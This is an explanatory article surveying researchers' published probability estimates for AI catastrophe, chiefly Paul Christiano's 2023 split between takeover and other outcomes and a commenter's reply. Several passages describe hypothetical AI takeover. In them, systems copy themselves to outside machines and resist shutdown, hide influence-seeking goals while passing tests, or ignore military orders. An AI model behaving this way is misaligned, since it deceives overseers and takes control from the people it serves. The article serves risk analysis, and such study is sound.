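# Researchers' published estimates of how AI catastrophe risk divides between takeover and multipolar failure

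## What these estimates measure

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI sometimes estimate, as a percentage, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe for humanity. A few have also divided that percentage among the ways the catastrophe could happen. AI systems might take control away from people. Companies and states, competing with one another and handing ever more of their work to AI, might end up with an outcome none of them chose. Or someone might deliberately use AI to do enormous harm.

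All of these figures are personal degrees of belief, since nobody can calculate a rate from past AI catastrophes. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys machine learning researchers and collects arguments about AI risk, includes in its *Scenarios and supporting arguments* the objections that none of the reasoning is rigorous and that an event as rare as human extinction should start from a very low probability. Anyone who accepts these objections should lower their estimate of the total risk, but the objections have much less bearing on how that risk divides between takeover and multipolar failure.

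### The paths

The widest term is *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. It includes a world in which people live on in comfort under machines or a dictator, but they and their descendants never again have a say in what happens. Many of the numbers therefore include outcomes in which people survive.

*AI takeover* is an outcome in which AI systems that do not share human values end up governing the world, whether or not people die. For example, a company's AI system might copy itself onto outside computers, earn money, and quietly gather machines and human helpers. When the authorities try to switch it off, they can't. That would be a *single-system takeover*, because one AI system outmatches everyone else. In a *multi-AI takeover*, many misaligned systems (those whose goals differ from what people want) take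 control, acting together or in parallel.

*Structural failure*, also known as multipolar failure, is a catastrophe caused by competition and interaction among many people, institutions and AI systems rather than by any one of them. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes several such scenarios in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the main one, companies that let AI manage them outcompete companies that don't, until a "production web" of automated firms trades mostly with itself. The web then uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need, and by then they depend on it too heavily to shut it down. *Gradual disempowerment* is the form of structural failure in which people slowly lose economic, political and cultural influence to AI systems.

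*Misuse* is catastrophe caused by people who deliberately use AI to do great harm. For example, a terrorist group that could never recruit good scientists might rent AI systems to do their work, then build and use a weapon that was previously out of its reach. AI Impacts argues that this risk should be taken seriously because few talented people will work for a cause that almost everyone hates, and that shortage protects the rest of us less if money can buy the same labour from a machine.

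*Human takeover* means that a person or small group uses obedient AI to seize lasting power. For example, a president could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that answer only to him, then cancel elections when nobody is left whose refusal could stop him. This is not an AI takeover, because the AI systems do what their owner wants, and some authors would classify it as misuse. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* treats the two as separate outcomes and leans towards the view that human takeover would be worse, partly because people can be vengeful or sadistic in ways that seem less likely for AI. Some researchers care about this distinction, which is lost when an estimate combines the two.

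AI could also lead to catastrophe in other ways. AI Impacts has a separate heading for accidents, in which AI helps to create a new weapon or hazardous technology and someone sets off a disaster that no one wanted. The researcher Wei Dai raised two stranger possibilities in a comment on an essay by Paul Christiano discussed below. Propaganda could become so effective that it leaves everyone more or less insane, or groups of people could settle different parts of the universe and each build a "utopia" that is in fact terrible. The *residual* is whatever probability an author leaves outside all the named paths.

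### Two questions in one

The division between takeover and multipolar failure combines the question of whether AI systems end up in control with the separate question of whether one system or many are responsible. A takeover by multiple AI systems fits both categories, so an author can correctly put it in either.

In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (2021), Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin show how common this awkward case is. They compare seven prominent stories of AI takeover on three variables. The first is speed, meaning whether AI capabilities jump suddenly or improve step by step. The second is the number of systems that take over. The third is alignment, meaning where the bad goals come from. Developers train an AI system on an objective, roughly a score that it learns to raise. In an outer alignment failure, the score rewards the wrong thing and the system pursues it. In an inner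 alignment failure, the system comes out of training with a goal that the developers never set.

| Scenario | What happens | Speed | Systems | Alignment failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | One system becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's | Fast | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy | Several systems become superintelligent within months and divide up industry and territory | Fast | Many | Outer |
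| What failure looks like, Part I | Many systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Many systems make the world look good to human judges, eventually by controlling the sensors | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Production Web | Automated companies maximise output until people cannot survive | Slow | Many | Outer |
| What failure looks like, Part II | Many systems behave well until they can safely stop | Slow | Many | Inner |
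| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | One of many systems pulls ahead and defeats the rest | Slow | One | Outer or inner |

Five of the seven scenarios involve many AI systems. Critch wrote two of those five, the flash economy and the Production Web, to illustrate multipolar failure, the supposed alternative to takeover. Clarke and Martin list the same two stories as takeovers because they define a takeover as any outcome in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions about the future, however the systems came to make them.

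This would not trouble Critch, who is interested in what he calls robust agent-agnostic processes, which tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, he soon rejoins the others, and it hardly matters who leads. Critch tells several versions of the Production Web story to show that it works the same way. The versions differ in whether managers or engineers lose their jobs to software first, and in whether banks fail to keep up or automate themselves. In every version, competitive pressure removes people because they are the slower producers.

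Critch then gives two explanations of the outcome. In the first, many agents destroyed humanity through their combined behaviour, each playing a significant part. In the second, competitive pressure to produce caused people to lose control and eventually die out. He considers the two compatible, as chemical and biological accounts of the human body are, but someone who focuses on the agents will try to give every AI system a strong preference against marginalising people, while someone who focuses on the process will try to weaken the competition. Critch wants both, and he worries that aligning or shutting down individual systems won't be enough. That concern is the main practical reason to care how an author divides the risk.

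The number of systems may also affect the risk of takeover itself. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed with a questioner that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems when there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each deployment. He added that the factors in his talk each make the situation a little worse, and that removing almost any one of them would still leave some risk. On that view, having many systems worsens the risk of takeover, so it makes little sense to count it as an alternative to takeover.

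### Christiano's whimper and bang

*What failure looks like* (2019), by Christiano, who formerly led work on language model alignment at OpenAI, contains the two stories people most often have trouble classifying as takeover or multipolar failure. The essay describes a future in which AI is broadly deployed. It sets aside the scenario in which one malicious system surprises its makers, at least for worlds where progress is not extremely fast.

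Part I describes what Christiano calls "going out with a whimper." Some goals are easier to measure than others. Trial and error works much better for reducing reported crime than for preventing crime, because nobody can reliably measure prevention. Machine learning widens this gap by searching through huge numbers of strategies. For a while, people notice when a measure stops tracking what they care about, and they patch it. Later the patching becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand it over to machines, which also pursue something measurable. Police forces end up creating a false sense of security and suppressing complaints. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies while advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money has an effect. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and a country that slows down falls behind.

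Part II concerns systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well because that gains it more influence. Testing for good behaviour may not help, because it can teach such a system to pass the tests. The system remains useful and looks harmless until people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. Then a shock, perhaps a war or a cyberattack, sets off cascading failures, after which powerful influence-seeking systems remain that people probably cannot remove. This is the bang, though Christiano allows for a quiet version in which military leaders give an order and find it ignored.

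Christiano's whimper and bang scenarios do not fit neatly under structural failure and multi-AI takeover, respectively. He writes that "there isn't a clean line" between a system whose measurable goal breaks down completely and one that wasn't pursuing the goal at all. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman also objected that the essay misleads readers into imagining a future without robot armies. Christiano replied that killer robots are not a short-term concern in Part I, the whimper scenario, because people can probably build systems that avoid overt killing. But he agreed that a robot takeover would follow soon afterwards in calendar time, perhaps after about a year. He had focused on the earlier period because it was the last point at which anyone could have changed the outcome.

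A single future can begin as a structural failure and end as a takeover. Researchers who classify it by the decisive mistake will call it structural, while those who classify it by who rules at the end will call it a takeover. Clarke and Martin classify by who rules at the end, so they count both parts of the essay as takeovers, even though they think there is a decent chance, maybe 50%, that AI systems in Part I would leave some people alone.

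### From probabilities to shares

An *absolute* probability is the chance that something happens at all. A *conditional* probability is the chance that it happens given that something else has, and a split by path becomes conditional once it takes the catastrophe for granted. The 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers asked for figures of the conditional kind, whereas individual authors often give absolute ones. To compare them one needs the *structural share*:

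structural share = P(catastrophe by structural failure) ÷ P(AI-related catastrophe by any path)

Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to takeover, 5% to structural failure, 5% to misuse and nothing to other causes. Her total is 20%, and her structural share is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. A second forecaster with a total of 2%, including half a percentage point for structural failure, has the same structural share, even though he thinks the overall risk is a tenth as large. Readers can multiply the first forecaster's 25% share by her 20% total to recover the absolute 5%, but if only the share is published, they can't tell how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

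The sum in the denominator works only if the paths are disjoint, meaning that no possible future belongs to more than one of them. For two overlapping paths A and B the rule is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

and a forecaster who leaves out the last term counts the overlap twice. Say that 3 of the 10 points for takeover in the example are multi-AI takeovers brought on by competition, and that she also enters them under structural failure, which then rises to 8%. The column now adds up to 23% although her real total is still 20%, and the apparent structural share is 8 ÷ 23, about 35%. She can repair this by giving the 3 points to takeover alone, for a share of 25%, or to structural failure alone, for a share of 40%. Her beliefs about the future are the same in both cases. The later comparison of real estimates has to allow for this.

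Ordinary labels tend to overlap because they name causes, and a catastrophe can have several. Critch gives the example of two hostile countries that have each built a system to detect an attack and retaliate with full force. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. This is an accident that better detectors might have prevented, but it is also structural, because the countries chose to deter threats with threats. Critch says the two labels are not mutually exclusive. Overlapping labels are fine in an essay about causes, but anyone adding up percentages needs a rule for these cases, such as classifying each future by its earliest cause or by its final one.

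### Why there are so few splits

Most people who publicly estimate the risk of AI catastrophe give a single number. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander collected several of these estimates in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*: 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, 3% for the philosopher Will MacAskill, 35% for the forecaster Eli Lifland, above 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, and 33% for Alexander himself if forced to choose. His list doesn't break the figures down by how the catastrophe would happen. People probably give one number partly because interviewers ask for one. Splitting the estimate also takes much more work, because the estimator has to define takeover and decide how to handle overlaps before the percentages mean anything.

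The same list gives Christiano's estimate as 10–20%, but Fortune (2023) reported that he told a podcast there was perhaps a 50-50 chance of "doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level. The totals alone don't show whether he had changed his mind or was answering a different question. He published a breakdown the same year.

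## Paul Christiano's 2023 estimate: takeover is just under half of a 46% risk

Christiano published his breakdown in April 2023 in a short post titled *My views on "doom"*. People often asked him how likely a really bad outcome from AI was, and the answer depends on the version of the question, so he answered several versions in one place. He explained in the comments that he mostly wanted to avoid confusion, because some people had misinterpreted numbers he quoted on a podcast. According to Fudzilla, he gave the podcast a 10–20% chance of AI takeover as well as the 50-50 chance of doom that Fortune reported. Christiano treats takeover as only one part of the total risk, so the two figures are compatible and he probably hadn't changed his mind.

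### Dying, and dying from AI

Christiano separates dying from having a bad future, since AI systems might take over without killing everyone. He allows that the world after such a takeover may not be terrible by an objective standard. But humanity would have given up control over its destiny, and he thinks that is pretty bad on average across the ways it could turn out.

He also distinguishes between dying from AI and dying soon after it arrives. AI and other technologies might greatly speed up change, and then something else might kill people. For example, two countries could fight a war with weapons that human scientists would have needed another fifty years to invent. Christiano wouldn't describe these deaths as "from AI," but they would come soon in calendar time, and he isn't sure the difference would comfort most people. He estimates the probability of deaths outside takeover separately.

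### The figures

| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build; 7% by smarter AI that those systems later build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death for other reasons; 15% other mistakes |

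Powerful AI here means AI that can make human labour obsolete. The ten years start only when somebody builds it, so the 46% is not a forecast for any particular date. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview from the same year, he gave timelines of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. If those figures refer to roughly the same kind of AI, he thought it more likely than not that the ten years would begin after 2040.

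The 15% for human-built AI includes any takeover that happens before human mental labour is basically obsolete. The other 7% covers futures in which the AI that people build doesn't take over but builds even smarter AI, and a takeover happens later. For example, a company might train a system whose goal is to help, then let it design a successor that turns out to have a different goal. Such cases make up almost a third of Christiano's takeover risk.

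The final 15% covers messing up the future in some other way while technology is moving very quickly. Christiano's examples are people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments. He doesn't elaborate, but an unwise commitment might be a constitution that AI systems enforce forever, written by people who hadn't foreseen everything they would later want to change.

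The rows of the table overlap. A takeover that kills most people within ten years belongs to all three, so adding 22, 20 and 46 would count it three times. The parts of the last row don't overlap, because Christiano describes the 9% as additional to takeover and the 15% as some other way of going wrong. Dividing each part by the total gives its share:

- takeover: 22 ÷ 46 ≈ 48%
- mass death for other reasons: 9 ÷ 46 ≈ 20%
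- other mistakes: 15 ÷ 46 ≈ 33%

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Christiano places slightly more than half of the risk, 24 points out of 46, outside takeover, which is surprising because he has spent his career trying to stop AI systems from taking over.

Scenarios in which most humans die within ten years account for 20 of the 46 points, or about 43% of the total. The other 26 points are 11 for takeovers that most people survive for at least that long and 15 for other mistakes. Christiano would answer 11% if asked how likely AI systems are to kill most people soon, but 46% if asked how likely humanity is to ruin its future.

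### What the figures leave out

Christiano gives no figure for single-system takeover, so the 22% doesn't show whether one system or many would be responsible. His descriptions elsewhere suggest that he mostly has many systems in mind. In Fudzilla's paraphrase of the podcast, the most likely way for people to die is for AI systems to turn on them after people have deployed AI everywhere. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warn of an out-of-control swarm of AI models trying to overthrow a government. But neither source gives a probability for how many systems would be involved.

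He gives no separate figure for misuse either. Terrorism would count as misuse, but the 9% also includes war, which might come from one leader's aggression or from an arms race that neither side wanted. Permanent dystopia is similarly hard to classify. A dictator with obedient AI could create one, which would be human takeover, or competition could produce one that nobody chose. Depending on how a reader sorts these cases, structural failure could account for almost none or almost all of the 24 points outside takeover. Its share would be larger if some takeovers also count as structural.

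Christiano also doesn't say how the 11 points of death through takeover divide between the AI that humans build and the AI that comes later. This became a problem when people tried to draw the estimate. Young (2023), in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, presented a flow diagram by Michael Trazzi and an interactive model of his own. He warned that the flows in Trazzi's diagram were guesses and might be wrong.

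A reader of Young's post objected that "good future" and "irreversibly messed up future" don't cover every possibility. For example, AI could keep an immortal dictator in power for a thousand years, after which he mellows or loses power, and things go well from then on. That future is clearly not good, but it isn't irreversibly bad. The objection is right, so the other 54% is not Christiano's probability of a good outcome, which he never gave.

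### How much precision the numbers can bear

Christiano calls the figures best guesses and doesn't claim to have a calibrated model that produces them. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. New evidence sometimes explains the change, but usually he is just putting an imprecise number on a belief that drifts.

Christiano asks readers to treat the percentages as having "0.5 significant figures." Rounding to one significant figure would turn 46% into 50%. He doesn't define half a figure, but one interpretation is to round each number to 3%, 10%, 30% or 100%, whichever is closest as a ratio. Then 7%, 9%, 11% and 15% all become 10%, and 20%, 22% and 46% all become 30%. At that level of precision, a takeover share slightly under half of the risk is no different from one slightly over half.

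Day-to-day changes in Christiano's estimates affect the shares only when the parts change by different proportions. If takeover stayed at 22% while the total ranged from 33% to 66%, takeover's share would range from two thirds to one third. A commenter suggested that he report his average answer and perhaps a 90% interval. That would have helped readers interpret the total, but to work out the range of the shares they would also need to know how the parts vary together.

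Christiano also cautions that only the 15% for takeover by human-built AI is really related to his job. On the other questions, he says he is just a person who has thought about them a bit in passing. He doesn't recommend deferring to the 15%, and definitely not to the other numbers. Those make up 31 of the 46 points and include everything that could count as structural failure without being a takeover. His post is therefore better evidence of how one careful researcher sees takeover than of how large the alternatives are.

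Even Christiano's estimates for alignment, the problem he works on, have varied. In AI Impacts' earlier *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he put AI alignment by itself at maybe "10% doominess." That figure was for how much of the future people might lose by getting alignment wrong, which is not quite the probability of a takeover. At a precision of half a significant figure, the difference between 10% and 15% is not meaningful.

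### If nobody tries to prevent a takeover

The published figures assume that people make realistic efforts to avoid disaster. One commenter wanted to separate the probability of catastrophe if AI governance is absent or mostly ineffective from the probability that society reacts correctly, and put the first at 95% or more.

Christiano replied that he would give perhaps a 50% chance of takeover with no policy effort to avoid it, compared with his 22% with realistic efforts. He then said the 50% should be compared with 15% instead, because it covered only takeover by AI systems that humans build. If the lack of effort continued indefinitely, he expected the chance of an eventual takeover to be more like 80–90%, as long as nothing else went wrong first.

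In Christiano's "no effort" hypothetical, nobody passes a lot of new laws against AI, but developers still sell AI systems to police forces and armies, which use them to enforce existing law and win wars. Companies might also fix much of the problem because they want a good product or because their employees are somewhat worried. Voluntary measures like these are hard to distinguish from regulation, and Christiano said that "no effort" didn't seem like a fully coherent scenario. The commenter later explained that the 95% applied to cases in which whatever people try turns out to be insufficient, which is a different condition and makes a high number much easier to defend.

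Still, Christiano saw the difference between 50% and 95% as a real disagreement. He felt he had very little idea how real a problem takeover would be, and he wasn't persuaded by the arguments that it is a strong default. He didn't know, for example, whether AI systems will behave well in training while hiding other goals, whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly will also be honest about hard ones, or how much intellectual work AI will do before it is able to take over. He had little sympathy for anyone confident either way.

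Christiano suggested that someone who is confident that the problem is real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover probabilities. Doubling 22% gives 44%, and if the other 24 percentage points stayed the same, takeover would rise from 48% of the total risk to about 65%. The other risks would probably shrink a little, because fewer futures would be left for them, and this would raise takeover's share further. Two people can therefore agree about war, dystopia and unwise commitments but report very different splits because they disagree about how hard it is to align AI.

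The exchange also shows that Christiano expects prevention to cut the risk from human-built AI by 70%, from 50% to 15%. He gives no comparable figures for the 24 points outside takeover, so it's unclear how much work on those risks would reduce them. A commenter noticed that Christiano considers the danger of humanity "going crazy" after it gets AI roughly comparable to the danger of takeover, and thought it could be a great opportunity if anyone found a workable approach, since so few people work on it. The reply was that this danger would probably be considerably harder to influence. It comes later, when people already have a huge amount of superhuman AI labour to help them, so work done today may matter less. That is a good reason not to assume that the largest share of the risk is the best one to work on, although the AI labour might not help if the people directing it are already going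 crazy.

### What the death figures mean

As one commenter explained, Christiano's 11% for death through takeover is part of his 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, so it leaves out any takeover that kills most people later. Dividing the 11% by the 22% for takeover can therefore understate the chance that a takeover kills most people. If those later deaths had a probability of 3%, for example, that chance would be 14 ÷ 22, or about 64%, instead of 50%.

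Someone also asked whether the 7% for takeovers "further down the line" was limited to the same ten years. Christiano answered that almost all of his takeover probability falls within ten years of powerful AI, and that he hadn't drawn the distinction because his views weren't precise enough. It's therefore reasonable to include the full 22% in a ten-year total. Some of the 11% could still fall outside that period, because AI systems could take over in year five and let most people die in year fifteen.

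Christiano used "most humans die" to mean that more than half of all people are killed, but in his 46% total he labeled the 9% for other mass death "additional extinction probability." He conceded that he had been imprecise and had assumed that, outside a takeover, the chance of most people dying shortly after AI arrives was very similar to the chance of everyone dying. A war that killed 60% of people, after which the rest recovered, would belong in the 20% but probably not in the 46%. The 9 points may therefore slightly overstate the existential risk from mass death outside a takeover.

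Christiano thinks people's survival after a takeover depends mainly on whether AI systems care at least a little about humans. They might, either because they picked up some ordinary morality in training or because their values are complicated and messy. He hadn't thought deeply about this question. Whether the chance of everyone dying is 10%, 50% or 90% matters, but it made little difference to what he chose to work on, because a world run by systems that don't care very much about people already seemed bad enough to him.

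### Whether it is all AI risk

Another commenter, who followed the subject closely, wanted a short name for the whole 46%. They had been using "AI-related x-risk," "AI x-risk" or "AI risk," but suspected that Christiano would object to some or all of these terms, since most of the 46% isn't "from AI" in his view. The commenter put the same outcome at 80–90% and had previously thought Christiano's estimate was closer to 20% than to 50%, apparently because they had mistaken his takeover estimate for his total.

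The structural share depends on what counts as "AI risk", since that sets the denominator. If the term covers only harm that AI systems inflict, the total is little more than the 22% for takeover. If it covers everything that goes permanently wrong in the decade after powerful AI, the total is 46%. The wider total is more useful for comparing takeover with multipolar failure, because the narrower one excludes most of the alternatives to takeover. However, the wider total also includes wars and bad decisions that AI may only have sped up.

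Reporters mostly dropped the distinction. When the US AI Safety Institute hired Christiano as its head of AI safety in 2024, an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* described him as known for predicting a 50% chance that AI development could end in "doom." That figure is close to his 46%, but the description doesn't show that takeover made up less than half of the risk.

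### His estimates in 2026

Christiano gave new figures in September 2026, when he joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He again said that such numbers are subjective beliefs and don't come from a model.

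This 15% is easy to confuse with the 15% from 2023. The older figure was for takeover by human-built AI, whenever people built it, while the newer one covers only three calendar years. The newer estimate is much more alarming because it is equally high despite the chance that nobody builds sufficiently powerful AI in that time.

In November he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, and opened by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He now described takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He said if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of takeover would be something like a coin flip. He hoped the real probability was much lower, but thought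 the risk remained exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

The coin flip is very close to the 50% he gave in 2023 for human-built AI if nobody tried to prevent a takeover. The conditions differ somewhat, but the similarity suggests that his greater alarm has a lot to do with timing. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him saying that his most obvious mistake was that things moved much faster than he anticipated. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at maybe one in three if development doesn't slow down. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in two months he had raised his probability of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two thirds, based on data he had low confidence in. Recent incidents probably contributed to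 his alarm too, since he wrote in September that they had made misaligned behaviour more than a theoretical possibility.

On the same podcast he said that the risk of takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk," a remark that Constantin (2026) turned into a headline figure in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He may not have meant that his estimate had more than doubled from September's 4%. He was plainly choosing between rough sizes, and 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% as a ratio. He added that the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers did not slow down to take precautions.

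These 2026 figures all concern takeover or loss of control, and Christiano gave no new numbers for mass death by other causes, permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. The 2023 post therefore remains his only split, and combining its 24 points for those other outcomes with his newer takeover figures would mix estimates from different years. A higher risk of takeover would raise takeover's share if nothing else changed. But faster progress would also give people less time to avoid wars and bad commitments, so the other 24 points might well have grown too.

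## A reply that leaves a third of the probability unclassified

Another researcher answered Christiano's 2023 post with his own split. He called it a quick sketch and kept it basic because he doesn't usually try to produce accurate probabilities for this sort of question. Several of his figures are similar to Christiano's, but he sets aside 33% for futures that fit none of his categories. The structural share depends almost entirely on how a reader treats that 33%.

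The commenter was probably Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who, according to the podcast Manifold, used to work at OpenAI forecasting the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The reply relies on an idea Ngo has written about elsewhere, and the commenter ends the exchange with "Yepp", a spelling Ngo uses in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, though neither clue proves that he wrote it.

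### Three guesses and the arithmetic

The commenter is pretty uncertain whether solving alignment or an AI takeover will happen first, but on balance he thinks alignment is the easier task. Given that one of the two happens, he puts 60% on alignment coming first and 40% on takeover. He adds that this may depend quite sensitively on deployment decisions. For example, a company could confine a new AI system to a laboratory to work on alignment research, or let it run the company's servers, which would make a takeover easier.

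His second guess is a 10% chance that misuse as a whole turns out existentially bad, because he expects AI to be very good at generating weapons, though he doesn't see particularly strong arguments for any one misuse catastrophe. His third is a 33% chance that what happens doesn't fit very well into any of his categories.

He doesn't show his working, but one calculation reproduces all his results. It sets aside the 33% first, which leaves 67%, then takes out misuse, and then divides what remains according to the race:

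- misuse: 0.67 × 0.1 ≈ 7%
- takeover: 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 24%
- fine: 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 36%
- unclassified: 33%

Takeover and misuse add up to 31%, which he calls "doom." The 0.9 prevents double counting by removing futures with a misuse catastrophe before the race begins. If misuse and takeover are independent and futures with both count as takeover instead, takeover rises to about 27% and the total stays at 31%.

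The commenter thinks many people would live pretty reasonable lives in about half of his takeover scenarios, so he puts the chance of everyone dying at 15–20%. Half of his 24% for takeover is 12%, and misuse could add up to 7 points, for a total of at most 19%. That total leaves out any deaths in the unclassified third.

### What the unclassified third does to the shares

The commenter has no category for structural failure. If gradual disempowerment happens without any system seizing control or anyone quite solving alignment, that future must fall into the unclassified third. If people had solved alignment first, the calculation would count the same outcome as "fine," which Critch would dispute.

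Taking the 36% at face value, the structural share depends on two unknowns. Let *c* be the fraction of the unclassified third that is catastrophic and *s* the fraction of those catastrophes that are structural. Then

structural share = (0.33 × *c* × *s*) ÷ (0.31 + 0.33 × *c*)

| Assumption about the unclassified third | Total risk | Structural share | Takeover share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of it is catastrophic | 31% | 0% | 77% |
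| It goes wrong as often as the other futures do, always structurally | 46% | 33% | 52% |
| All of it is catastrophic, half of it structural | 64% | 26% | 38% |
| All of it is catastrophic and structural | 64% | 52% | 38% |

The second row uses the rate of doom among the futures he classified, which is 31 of 67 points, or about 46%. All four rows are consistent with what the commenter published. Anyone who quotes him as believing that takeover makes up 77% of the risk is assuming that nothing in the unclassified third goes badly wrong.

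The commenter would probably reject the last row, because he thinks the world is robust and that derailing it takes active effort. But he left a third of the probability unclassified because he doubts his own picture of the world, so we can't infer much from it about what that third contains. Surveyed researchers also left about 20% for "other scenarios," but they were dividing up catastrophes, whereas the commenter's third may include good futures.

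### Giving a number to uncertainty without odds

The commenter calls his 33% *Knightian uncertainty*, which normally means uncertainty that nobody can put odds on. The economist Frank Knight distinguished it in 1921 from risk, where the odds are known. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay criticizing attempts to calculate the probability of doom, illustrates risk with the London merchant John Graunt. In 1662 Graunt used parish death records to work out that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before age six, a calculation that anyone with the same records could check.

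Strictly defined, Knightian uncertainty can't be given a probability, so "33% Knightian uncertainty" is a contradiction. The phrase makes sense if 33% is an ordinary probability that his categories are inadequate, and the Knightian uncertainty is about what happens in that case. Similarly, a doctor might think there is a one in three chance that her patient has none of the diseases on her list, but have no idea which other disease it would be.

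*Three Kinds of Not-Knowing* (Dubach, 2026) describes a framework that separates uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown, from ignorance, where even the categories are unknown. An investor who doesn't know how likely a company is to default faces uncertainty, because he still knows that it either will or won't. The commenter's third is closer to ignorance. Calling it "Knightian" may also mislead readers about the other 67% of his estimate, which doesn't rest on known odds either. Knight's own best example of uncertainty was people forming opinions about the future course of events, which describes the 60–40 race just as well.

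The estimate is coherent, but it gives a range for the total risk, from 31% to 64%, which is awkward to act on. Suppose a government will halt AI development if the risk of catastrophe is above 50%. It wouldn't halt development based on Christiano's estimate of 46%, however shaky that estimate is. The commenter's range includes values above and below 50%, so the government would have to put its own odds on the unclassified futures being catastrophic.

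In a comment on the Cosmos Institute essay, a reader argued that if you don't know whether a model's errors make an outcome more or less likely, the model's number is still your best guess. This argument could fill the gap in the reply if we assume that unclassified futures go wrong as often as the others, which gives a total of 46%. That is a reasonable default for someone who doesn't know which way the errors go, but the commenter may have a view, since he thinks the world is hard to derail.

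*Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* argues that such odds are unknowable even in principle. One objector compares AI with an asteroid strike. Scientists who had never seen a giant object hit a planet could still use physics and geology to work out what would happen. Similarly, the objector says, an ideal reasoner could learn an enormous amount about AI risk from what we already know about algorithms, geopolitics and economics. This may be true, but the scientists at least know to consider an impact, while the commenter may have left the relevant event off his list.

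Ngo has defended this kind of allowance in an argument about safety cases, which are detailed written arguments that a system is safe. Another researcher said that his probability of doom would halve if AI companies routinely published rigorous safety cases. Ngo objected that many other factors matter as much or more, including many that "people simply have not thought of yet." He regarded allowing for such factors as a common-sense correction that almost everyone makes implicitly when giving probabilities. The other researcher conceded that he might need to adjust his estimate, but he still found his original reasoning compelling because, when he imagined how the future might go, publishing rigorous safety cases removed about half of the futures in which people lose control.

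Under the reply's numbers, a reform that cut the chance that takeover wins the race from 40% to 20% would lower takeover risk from 24% to 12% and the classified risk from 31% to 19%, a drop of about 39%. If the unclassified third contributes another 15 points, as in the second row of the table, and the reform doesn't affect them, the total would fall from 46% to 34%, a drop of about 26%. Any one reform can remove a smaller share of the total risk when more of that risk comes from dangers nobody has thought of.

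In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, Ngo advises people who give numerical credences to say that the numbers would change under a different view of Knightian uncertainty. They might, for example, give a figure for their "inside view," meaning what their own model implies before they allow for its being wrong. The commenter's inside view would be 36% takeover and 10% misuse, for a total of 46%. Setting aside a third of the probability lowers the total to 31%, though he is no more optimistic about the futures he can describe.

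### Why the figures resemble Christiano's

| | Christiano | The reply | The reply if unclassified futures go wrong as often as the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 22% | 24% | 24% |
| Second category | 9% (mass death for other reasons) | 7% (misuse) | 7% |
| Everything else that goes wrong | 15% (other mistakes) | No figure | 15% |
| Total | 46% | 31% | 46% |

The last column nearly matches Christiano's in every row. The match is probably a coincidence, because the commenter never gave those figures and the second row compares categories that only partly overlap. But it shows that the two could have nearly the same beliefs and publish very different splits. Takeover is 48% of Christiano's total and 77% of the commenter's published total, but the commenter's share would be 52% if the unclassified futures were as dangerous as the others.

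The commenter noticed that many of his numbers were similar to Christiano's. He guessed that this was mostly because explicit credences are so uninformative in this domain. He said he usually doesn't focus on producing them because he doesn't find them very useful.

The commenter's 24% for takeover depends heavily on his odds for the race. If he had called the race 50–50, takeover would be 30%, and if he had favoured alignment by 70 to 30, it would be 18%. Someone pretty uncertain about the race would struggle to defend any of these three figures over the others. Two people can therefore arrive at 22% and 24% without sharing much of a model. The commenter was also replying to a post that contained Christiano's numbers, which may have influenced his own. For both reasons, the agreement on takeover is weak evidence that either figure is right.

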